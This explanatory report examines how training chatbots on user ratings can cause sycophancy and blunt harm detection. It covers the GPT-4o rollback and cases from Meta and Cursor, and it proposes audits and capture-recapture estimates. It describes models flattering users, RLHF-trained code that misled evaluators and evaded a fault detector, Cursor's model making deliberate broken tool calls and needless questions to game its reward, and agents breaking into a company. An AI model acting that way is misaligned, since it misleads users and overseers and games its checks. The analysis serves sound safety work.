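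Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude about relationships were especially likely to distort users' beliefs or judgement, so a company should be cautious about treating more hearts there as good news. But Han and colleagues did not count harmed users, and a warmer tone may well have caused much of the increase.

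The hearts reward model also tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely respond positively to a refusal. Filtering the unsafe examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score to correct for this.

### Quality can fall while the score rises

An older experiment shows why a company might not notice that it has trained too much on ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose score counted as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. At first both scores rose, but with more optimisation the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell.

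For best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, they found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The first term is the benefit of stronger selection, and the second is the damage from exploiting the small reward model's errors. R peaks at d = α/(2β).

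If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, quality (R) peaks at 1 when the system picks the best of about 150 answers and falls to about 0.66 when it picks the best of 60,000. A company that saw only the small model's score would have no reason to stop at 150.

Larger reward models and more training data generally improved the gold score. The experiment used no real people, so it shows how a learned score can fail but doesn't measure how often users fail to notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that, like KTO, train the chat model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

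### How much flattery comes from preference training?

Preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers, may not be the main cause of sycophancy, although it is commonly assumed to be. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three tests of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

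Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. On the test of flattering personal advice, the models scored between 41% and 53% after their initial training on large amounts of text, and between 75% and 84% after then learning to imitate example answers. Preference training changed the scores by no more than four points in either direction.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Models with only initial training rarely abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user, but every version with further training did so. Yang and colleagues, however, had found that their models gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases even at the earliest stage. The two studies measured this behaviour differently, so it is unclear how much of it comes from initial training,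 but both make it hard to blame preference training alone.

On this evidence, a company that stops using ratings in the hope of ending flattery may find that its next model flatters users anyway. The evidence is less informative about live feedback, because the open models learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from repeated rounds of ratings by users the model could recognise. General tests of sycophancy also largely missed the targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

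### Did people become worse at spotting mistakes?

These experiments mainly measure what models do, or how good their answers are. Sharma and colleagues tested which answers Anthropic's reward model favoured. These measurements don't show whether people notice a smaller share of the harm after training. Wen and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking evaluators to judge answers from before and after training.

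The experiments used three training set-ups. The first was the test described earlier, with questions about a long passage. The second used the same kind of questions, but its reward model had learned from general user preferences. After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators did not accept fell from 53% to 30%. The third used programming problems, and the share of faulty programs that evaluators did not accept fell from 70% to 52%. The evaluators spent about as long on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the drop.

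The programming result closely resembles training that removes only the faults people notice. The researchers rewarded programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. Faulty programs from the trained model often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the model before this training typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. An automatic detector that had almost perfectly identified faults deliberately planted in another model did little better than guessing on the trained model's programs.

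However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found serious problems in that study's code. During training, it cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, the model could improve its score only by sounding convincing. The reward model never saw the passages.

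Chandna and colleagues repeated the second set-up with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two set-ups. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, which makes that result the strongest evidence of the three.

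Wen and colleagues replied that companies with limited computing power also shorten their training data, and that real people with little time cannot check a long article. The second point applies particularly well to user ratings. The woman with the blood thinner could not tell from the chatbot's answer whether the dose was safe, so an immediate rating from her would have been weak evidence of whether the answer was right. But a chatbot often has the information it needs to answer correctly, unlike the model that saw only a fragment of the passage.

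The criticism also weakens the case made by Williams and colleagues, who had cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that real people can be misled in similar ways. Carroll, one of the critics, helped lead the Williams project. The critics still accept that training on user feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial products. They object to using Wen and colleagues' figures to estimate how much ordinary training with paid annotators rewards models for misleading people.

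## What happened when companies trained live products on user feedback?

Unlike these experiments, a real product has, for example, customers who complain in public and managers who must decide whether to launch. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described what went wrong with a product they trained at least partly on how people used it. The companies chose what to publish, so their accounts can show how a feedback channel failed or helped, but not how often that happens. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives an outside account of OpenAI's case, drawing on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

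### OpenAI adds thumbs ratings to the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that for each such update, its engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. This update's changes included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

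The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this together. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer leads by

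(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w.

With w at 0.3, the frank answer still leads by 0.1. Suppose better memory then lets the model flatter people more personally, so the thumbs signal favours flattery by 2.5 points instead of 2. The frank answer now trails by 0.05, and training starts to favour flattery. Without the thumbs signal, the change to memory would not have affected which answer training favours.

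OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from the teams that examined the update, who concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested several candidates on a small share of users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge these tests. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them in a test, whether its answers have become more useful or just more flattering. The tests could therefore show whether the training pleased users, but not whether pleasing them was a good goal. Counting return visits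 doesn't solve this, because people also return for flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more inclined to use the sycophantic model again.

Some of the people who tried the model by hand were less impressed. A member of Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that HH had felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and extravagant in its praise of users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because it had done well with users in the tests.

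The testers had no measurement to support their impression, so the managers had to weigh it against several favourable numbers. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health, but it had not yet added its research on emotional reliance to the launch process.

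### Complaints reveal the fault within days

The release began on Thursday 24 April, and OpenAI watched early usage and other signals, including user feedback, over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of the model. Fortune reports that the rollback was complete for free users by Tuesday afternoon.

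User feedback had helped to cause the fault, but it also helped to reveal it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe complaints from OpenAI's most vocal users that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Neither account reveals whether thumbs-down ratings rose after the launch. It is quite possible that they didn't, and that OpenAI learned of the problem only because people described it in words.

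The launch probably revealed more than the A/B test partly because of its scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 50,000 was annoyed enough to complain in public, a full launch would produce 10,000 complaints, while a test on 500,000 people would produce ten. After a launch, users can also see what ChatGPT told other people. Someone whose business plan it called brilliant may believe it until they see that it also praised the soggy cereal cafe. A thumbs rating can't easily capture that discovery because it covers only one person's conversation.

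The rollback solved only part of the problem. OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to a version from late March, known internally as GG. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Users' complaints had revealed a sudden change, but they were much less useful for judging how sycophantic the model already was. Allan Brooks began the conversation that led to his delusion in May, after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Their reporting does not link each case to a particular version of the model, and some of these people might have become ill anyway.

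If GG, the restored model, was already sycophantic before the new thumbs signal, that signal can't fully explain the sycophancy. But thumbs ratings may have influenced GG too. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the rollback, describes them as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models how to behave. Outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed without comparing models trained with and without them.

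OpenAI already had reasons to doubt its measures of success. In March, Altman had received the emails from enraptured users, and researchers at OpenAI and MIT had published the results of a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent use could therefore be a warning sign, although the results do not prove that it harmed people, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI later launched HH partly because people came back to it more often.

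Based on this result, the safety researchers had the idea of suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. But they weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The study gave the company evidence from outside the feedback channel, but nobody was required to act on it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

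### What became of OpenAI's promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates and let some volunteers try new models early. In its first statement, it had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

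OpenAI kept the promise to test for sycophancy, at least at first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. OpenAI also labelled a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, and found sycophancy 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Labelling a random sample is a much better check than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it also catches flattering answers that users liked.

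Still, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. It does not say whether the same automatic grader produced both that reward and the later measurements. If so, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler forms. The grader would then have served as both training signal and harm detector, as users' ratings had before.

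OpenAI also continued to train on user reactions with GPT-5, which uses a router to decide whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include which responses users prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Experts considered the new model safer, so these complaints were pushing OpenAI away from an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal than an immediate thumbs-up, but it can go wrong in the same way if a company measures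 it by whether people return, because a dependent user returns every day.

OpenAI was adding safeguards in the same month. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%, and introduces a set of tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

By August 2026, OpenAI was identifying small updates to ChatGPT's default model by month and publishing test results for them, as it had promised. Its report on that month's update covers mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

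The August report also describes conflicting evidence, similar to the conflict before the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI had tested the new GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad replies. In the conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% with June's model. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users. It launched the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the results differed.

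This seems to conflict with the promise to block launches over worrying proxy measurements. But OpenAI had built the simulated conversations around difficult cases, and the new model did better on them than the May version. It also did about as well as the June version on another set of self-harm tests. And this time the live test apparently checked for bad responses, whereas the 2025 tests had measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI does not explain how it found the bad responses, so it is unclear how reassuring the live test was.

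OpenAI now has at least one alignment check that can hold back a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests the model had to pass before most staff could use it. OpenAI introduced these tests because of the model's hacking abilities and because its agents had broken into another company, so they don't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because a model was too flattering.

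### Meta decides against training directly on thumbs

Nie and colleagues at Meta considered a similar use of ratings for the models behind the company's AI characters. They trained models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these models largely agreed with the main reward model, which Meta had trained on the preferences of paid annotators. But the team judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because a chat model could raise its score in several ways without improving.

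Users tend to press thumbs-up as they leave a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to earn thumbs-up would learn to produce more of these pleasantries, a problem Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy. When Han and colleagues trained another Meta model on heart reactions, it did learn to say goodbye too often.

Thumbs ratings also discourage useful questions. When a character asks what the user means, the user usually answers without rating the question and gives a thumbs-up only to the final reply. The predictor therefore scores a long answer higher than a short request for clarification, even when it's still unclear what the user wants.

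The predictor can also do fairly well from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the reply, because the balance of positive and negative ratings differs greatly between, for instance, romantic role-play and requests for images. It also gave too much weight to how pleased the user had seemed earlier. Both problems would affect a harm detector too. For example, if more people started using the characters for a kind of conversation that usually gets good ratings, the overall rating would improve even if every reply stayed the same.

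### A Meta model that scored too well

Meta released eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. Version 12 was the main disappointment, and its failure gave the engineers another reason not to train directly on predictions of users' behaviour. The main reward models had learned from annotators who compared responses and chose the more engaging one, not from users' thumbs ratings. Meta also experimented with adding predictions of users' behaviour to the reward, but Nie and colleagues do not say whether it did so for version 12.

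Before a release, Meta had the reward models compare the new version's replies with the previous version's. The new version's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 50% means no improvement. Successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. Version 12 scored 70.7% on user traffic, the conversations from the public product. On internal traffic, from people testing the model for Meta, it scored only 43.7%, which means it lost more comparisons than it won.

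Meta then ran a week-long A/B test and measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth is how much the people who used them at all did so. Meta calculated the change in each as

lift = 100 × (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1).

With version 12, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

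Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards replies that the reward models could not judge reliably. A separate count supported this, since the model had also begun to use far more emojis. For later versions, they changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data, and emoji use fell. They also adopted a ceiling of 65% on the reward-model win rate, with 60% as the ideal. (Elsewhere they write that they kept win rates below 70%.)

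A ceiling on the score makes sense if the score is reliable only for replies similar to those that annotators have judged. A modest win rate suggests improvements that the reward model can score accurately, whereas a very high one may mean that the model is exploiting the reward model's errors. Stopping early is also a reasonable response to the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured, in which true quality rises at first and then falls as the score keeps climbing.

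Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the 65% ceiling, and engagement improved again. But that figure is based on one failure and a few successes. It also limits only a single update, so several updates just below it could together move the model as far as one update above it. Meta reduced this risk by collecting new annotations and retraining the reward models along the way. This was necessary because a reward model trained on data up to November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 61.9% of a new batch from December. The next reward model, which was also trained on that batch, reached 74.2%.

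Meta's system also feeds the model's own style back into training, because the practice prompts come from recent conversations with the product. In one experiment, the engineers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chat model was copying emojis from earlier turns. A bad habit can therefore become more common in a live product even when the reward doesn't encourage it.

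Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting. Individual versions sometimes got worse in some respect, such as refusing harmless requests, and later versions recovered. They add that this works only if somebody is monitoring the relevant quantity. The main quantities they tracked include refusals, emojis, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not flattery or dependence. Positive sentiment rose from about 45% of replies to 60%, which they treat as an improvement. It may have been one, but a more flattering model would produce the same increase.

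The A/B test has a similar limitation, because engagement was the goal. It showed that people used version 12 less. If a version had harmed people by making them dependent on a character, they would have used it more, and it would have looked like a success in the test.

### Cursor updates its model every few hours

Cursor relies much more directly on its users to train Composer, its coding model. Jackson and colleagues described the process in March 2026. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (pieces of text and code) from its use and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, runs standard tests to check that nothing has become much worse and releases the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours.

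Updating quickly lets Cursor train on users' reactions to the model it is about to update, or to one very close to it. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to keep reinforcing a habit past the point where doing so helped users.

In Cursor's A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These results suggest that Composer became more useful. Whether an edit remains is better evidence than a rating, because programmers usually delete code that doesn't work. But they also keep code with security flaws they haven't noticed.

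Composer also learned two tricks. One was to make the broken tool calls mentioned earlier, which let it avoid a penalty on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in the training data as examples of bad behaviour.

Composer's other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. This trick was harder to distinguish from good work because programmers often want a model to ask before it changes something, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor was monitoring that rate, so it noticed the problem and changed the reward.

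At Meta, training on thumbs ratings would probably produce too few questions, the opposite of the problem at Cursor, because a model that asks a question misses the chance of a thumbs-up. Cursor's model avoided a penalty by asking, and neither company's reward measured whether the question was worth asking.

### Is every reward hack a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure, is a bigger risk in a live product than in a simulation, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation just earns the model a higher score, whereas users of a live product want to get something done, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

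This argument has some merit. A mistake in a simulated test can persist for months without inconveniencing anyone, and simulated users can't report faults publicly. The GPT-4o update supports the argument, since OpenAI's tests missed a fault that its customers reported almost immediately. A company that can release a new version within hours can also act on such a report quickly.

Cursor's own examples support a weaker claim, though. Engineers caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring a count of edits. Jackson and colleagues mention no complaints about the questions, which the reward based on user reactions was encouraging. They also don't explain how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls. The hacks did become bug reports, but an engineer had to write at least one of those reports.

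The argument also depends heavily on the condition that the reward truly captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward then means a better model by definition. That is true, but reward hacking happens because the reward does not fully capture what users want. Users' frustration can reveal this gap only if they can see the problem, as they can when a program crashes. Users are satisfied with the billing program that will delete customer records at the end of the year, and its code stays in place, so both of Cursor's published measures of quality improve.

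Delay makes such faults harder to trace. Cursor's training can use only reactions that have already arrived, usually within an hour of an edit. If a fault takes 30 days to appear, a company that releases a version every five hours will have released up to 144 versions by then, and may have rewarded the same mistake many times. An engineer would also have to work out which version wrote the faulty code and whether the current one still makes the mistake.

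Live use is therefore a good way to correct faults that soon annoy people or that change something the company already monitors. It does little about harms that please the user or fall on somebody else. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations gave the model good ratings, so they would have had no reason to file a bug report.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the company optimised | What went wrong | What revealed it |
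|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Several rewards, including a new one from thumbs ratings | Flattery and validation of harmful impulses | Testers' unease before launch; users' complaints after it |
| Meta, version 12 | Mainly annotators' preferences for engaging replies | Overfitting and too many emojis | Win rates that disagreed; a weak A/B test; a count of emojis |
| Cursor, broken tool calls | Users' reactions to a coding model | Deliberate errors on difficult tasks | Not stated |
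| Cursor, avoided edits | The same, with part of the reward based on edits | Questions in place of risky edits | Monitoring of the edit rate |

Where the source of the warning is known, the warning came from something other than the score the company was trying to raise. At OpenAI, it came from people's descriptions of the model, while the approval ratings showed no problem before the launch. At Meta and Cursor, it came mainly from metrics that the company had not been training on. A company that trains on one signal therefore has good reason to watch others, but they help only if someone has the authority to act on them. At OpenAI, testers raised concerns before the launch and managers overruled them.

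The accounts probably make live products look more self-correcting than they are, because a company can write only about the faults it found. These faults were fairly conspicuous: absurd praise, a surge of emojis and a coding model that stopped editing code. If training had also taught one of these models to give worse advice that users liked, the company might not know, and the case would be missing from the table.

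None of the companies measured whether its feedback channel became less sensitive to harm. To do that, OpenAI would have needed to know, both before and after the update, how many of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic and what share of those got a thumbs-down. It had no count of sycophantic answers in April 2025. When it later compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, it labeled a random sample of answers, but the calculation also requires users' ratings of those answers. If people rate about one answer in a thousand, OpenAI would need about 100,000 sycophantic answers from each model to find 100 with any rating. That is far too many to label by hand, but OpenAI already had an automatic grader that could do it.

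## How could training and harm detection be given separate channels?

A company could keep the thumbs ratings for training and add a harm report form that it never trains on, but training on the ratings can still make the form less sensitive. Suppose that in March a chatbot harms 1,000 people, 40% of them realise it, and half of those fill in the form. The company gets 200 reports, so the form detects 20% of the cases. Over the summer the company trains the model on thumbs ratings alone, and the model's wrong answers become more convincing. In September the chatbot again harms 1,000 people, but only 12% of them realise it. Half of those still fill in the form, so the company gets 60 reports and the form's sensitivity falls to 6%.

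People who use the form talk to the same model as people who click thumbs up or down. If training changes what users notice, it affects every channel that depends on their noticing, including support tickets and angry social media posts. Only a source that doesn't depend on what users notice can reveal the change.

A harm form is still worth having, and a company can combine it with four other designs.

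| Design | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate harm form | Users report harm on a form that the company never trains on | Staff to read the reports | Misses whatever users don't notice |
| Reserved feedback | The company sets aside a random share of all feedback for detection | Fewer examples for training and for comparing models | The same model can mislead the users in the reserved share |
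| Random checks of conversations | People or classifiers look for harm in randomly chosen conversations | Expert time and users' privacy | Misses harm that happens after the conversation |
| Delayed survey | The company asks a random sample of users, weeks later, what happened | Slow answers, many refusals | Too small for rare harms |
| Separate team | Investigators have their own access, budget and goals | Extra staff, slower repairs | Other teams may ignore them |

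### A harm form and the conversation behind it

On a good harm form, users report whether an answer hurt someone or could have. The form attaches the conversation and lets investigators reply to the user. The reports go into a store that the training staff can't open.

That isn't enough if the conversation can reach the training staff some other way. The woman with the blood thinner might fill in the form and also press thumbs-down. She might have left training switched on, or typed an angry reply that a program picks up as implicit feedback. The company therefore has to mark the conversation and keep it out of every training set.

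Training would lose very little data, since a few thousand harm reports are a tiny fraction of the ratings a large company collects. Most of the work is in reading what people submit. Some people will use the form to complain about their bills, and others will report a dangerous answer with an ordinary thumbs-down, so investigators would also need to check a sample of thumbs-down comments.

### Reserving a share of the feedback

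Reserved feedback is a randomly chosen share of all feedback that the company never uses for training or for choosing between models. Reserving all of a user's feedback works better than reserving individual messages. If someone complains twice about the same fault, and one complaint goes into training while the other goes into the reserve, the reserve is no longer separate from the training data.

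The reserve is most useful as a source of test questions. The company can ask a new model the questions that led to the reserved complaints and have experts grade the answers. If the model does well on the questions it trained on but badly on the reserved ones, it has learned those particular cases but not how to avoid the fault in general.

Each time engineers look at the result and change the model, the reserve loses some of its value, for the reason that Dwork and colleagues demonstrated with random data. The simplest protection is to use fresh questions for every round. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of examples this takes in total:

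n ≥ T ln(2T/δ) ÷ (2ε²),

where T is the number of rounds, ε is the largest error the company will accept in the measured share, and δ is the chance it will accept of exceeding that error in any round. For 20 launches, an error of two percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the company needs about 167,000 graded examples. A single check needs about 4,600. A large chatbot company could collect that many ratings, but few companies could find that many written complaints, and experts couldn't grade them all by hand.

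A reserve doesn't protect against the problem with the second button. If the company in the example had reserved a tenth of its harm reports, reports in the reserve would have fallen from about 20 to about 6, the same misleading drop as in the rest. A company should also still read reserved reports. Somebody has to immediately see any credible report of a dangerous dose, reserved or not, so the restriction should apply to how engineers use the reports.

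### Checking conversations at random

Auditors who read randomly chosen conversations can find harm that users haven't noticed, as Sharma and colleagues showed when they looked for disempowerment in a week of Claude conversations. Auditors can also see some harm to people outside the conversation, such as the sister who never gets her apology.

The rarer the harm, the more conversations auditors have to check. If 1% of conversations are harmful, they have to check about 15,000 to find 150 cases, which takes 1,250 hours at five minutes each. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one Claude conversation in 1,300, so finding 150 cases would require checking nearly 200,000. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, it would require checking 15 million.

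For these harms, a classifier has to do most of the screening. People can then check the conversations it flags, but they also need to check a sample of those it passes. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 200,000 conversations, and people find that 120 of those are harmful. They also read 2,000 of the remaining 198,000 and find one harmful conversation. At that rate, there would be about 99 among the 198,000, which suggests that the classifier missed nearly half of the harmful conversations. An estimate based on one case is very rough, but without it the company would have assumed that the classifier missed nothing.

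The auditors must also be able to recognise the harm. A pharmacist would spot the wrong dose, but a general reviewer might find the answer as convincing as the user did. A company would also make its audit classifier unreliable for auditing if it used the classifier as a training reward, as OpenAI may have done with its sycophancy grader.

Even a careful expert cannot see some harms. Arturo Béjar (2023), who led online safety work at Facebook, told a US Senate committee that when teenagers there reported their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outside observers in half of the cases. For example, a joke about someone's weight may hurt that person without seeming harmful to a stranger. An audit of chatbot conversations would probably miss some harm for the same reason, although Béjar's evidence comes from posts between people who knew each other's lives.

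### Asking people weeks later

Only users can report some consequences, so a company also has to ask them. It can wait a while, then survey a random sample of all users, not just those who complained, about what came of the advice. By then, someone who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up may have lost a friend because of it.

Béjar concluded from his years at Facebook that the best way to judge a support process was to ask people, "Did you get help with what you needed?" After he returned to the company in 2019, he ran a much larger survey of bad experiences on Instagram. In internal slides that came out in a lawsuit, Instagram (2024) justified the survey by saying that an existing measure focused on content that broke the rules, which left out other bad experiences, and that the company's many sources of user feedback were too different to compare.

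The survey ran for twelve days in 2021. It asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of harm, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, an account of the results by the campaign group CCDH. Béjar's *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* reports that 13% of the surveyed users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. The company could not have got that figure by counting complaints, because nobody knew what share of such advances teenagers reported.

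A survey can also detect harm without asking users what caused it. In an A/B test, the company could ask both groups whether they had fallen out with a relative or needed medical care in the past month. If the group with the new model answers yes more often, the new model is probably responsible, even if nobody in the group suspects it. Anthropic's survey of Claude Code users is less suitable for this because it asks for a reaction during the session, before most consequences have appeared.

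Surveys are slow, and people can ignore them. Those in hospital or in the middle of a delusion are especially unlikely to give a useful answer. Even a survey as large as Instagram's would include only two or three victims of a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

### Estimating the harms that nobody found

User reports and audits both miss some harms, but the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many. This method is called capture-recapture, and epidemiologists borrowed it from ecologists who count animals. Suppose auditors look for harms without knowing which ones users have reported. If users had already reported 30% of the harms the auditors find, then users probably report about 30% of all harms.

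*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the standard formula for two sources:

total = (number in source A × number in source B) ÷ number in both.

In the example of the harm form, suppose that auditors find 150 harms in March and 150 in September.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that users reported | 200 | 60 |
| Harms that auditors found | 150 | 150 |
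| Harms in both lists | 30 | 9 |
| Estimated total | 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000 | 60 × 150 ÷ 9 = 1,000 |
| Sensitivity of the reports | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |

The overlap shows that harm hasn't changed and that users are reporting less of it. A manager who saw only the reports would think that harm had fallen by 70%.

The company can be fairly sure that its reports have become less sensitive, even if it can't say precisely how much harm there is. Sensitivity is the share of audited harms that users also reported, which was 30 out of 150 in March and 9 out of 150 in September. The 95% ranges for these shares are about 14–27% and 3–11%, which don't overlap. The estimated totals are less certain. With a standard correction for small numbers, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* also uses, they are 978 in March and 920 in September. Their 95%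 ranges are about 700 to 1,260 and 440 to 1,400, so harm could have fallen or risen considerably.

Twenty percent is a high reporting rate to assume. If users reported only one harm in a thousand, auditors who found 150 harms would probably find none of them in the user reports. The company would then do better to estimate the total from the audit alone. If auditors check a random 5% of conversations and recognise nearly all the harms in them, the total is about 20 times the number they find. Dividing the number of reports by that total gives the sensitivity.

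### When the two sources miss the same things

Capture-recapture assumes that the sources are independent, meaning auditors are as likely to find a harm that users reported as one that users didn't report. Drawing conversations at random helps but doesn't guarantee independence, because a harm that is obvious to users is often obvious to auditors too.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 harms are easy to notice and 600 are hard. Users report 180 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. Auditors find 120 easy ones and 30 hard ones. The totals are still 200 and 150, but now about 55 harms appear in both lists, nearly all of them easy. Using the formula, the company would estimate 545 harms in total and a sensitivity of 37%, when the true figures are 1,000 and 20%.

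Disease statistics have the same bias. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* points out that doctors are less likely to test for and report milder cases of whooping cough. More generally, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the method underestimates the total when a case in one source is more likely to be in the other, and overestimates it when the case is less likely to be.

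The overlap between audits and complaints will be too large if auditors start from conversations that users complained about or use a classifier trained on complaints. It will be too small if they skip those conversations because another team is handling them. Estimating easy-to-detect and hard-to-detect harms separately and adding the results helps, as does adding a third source, such as a delayed survey. But no calculation can account for a kind of harm that none of the sources detect.

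The company also has to recognise when a report and an audit finding describe the same event. If it has removed the names from its feedback, it may fail to match the two and overestimate the total. Both groups need to use the same categories of harm, or one will count an event that the other would not.

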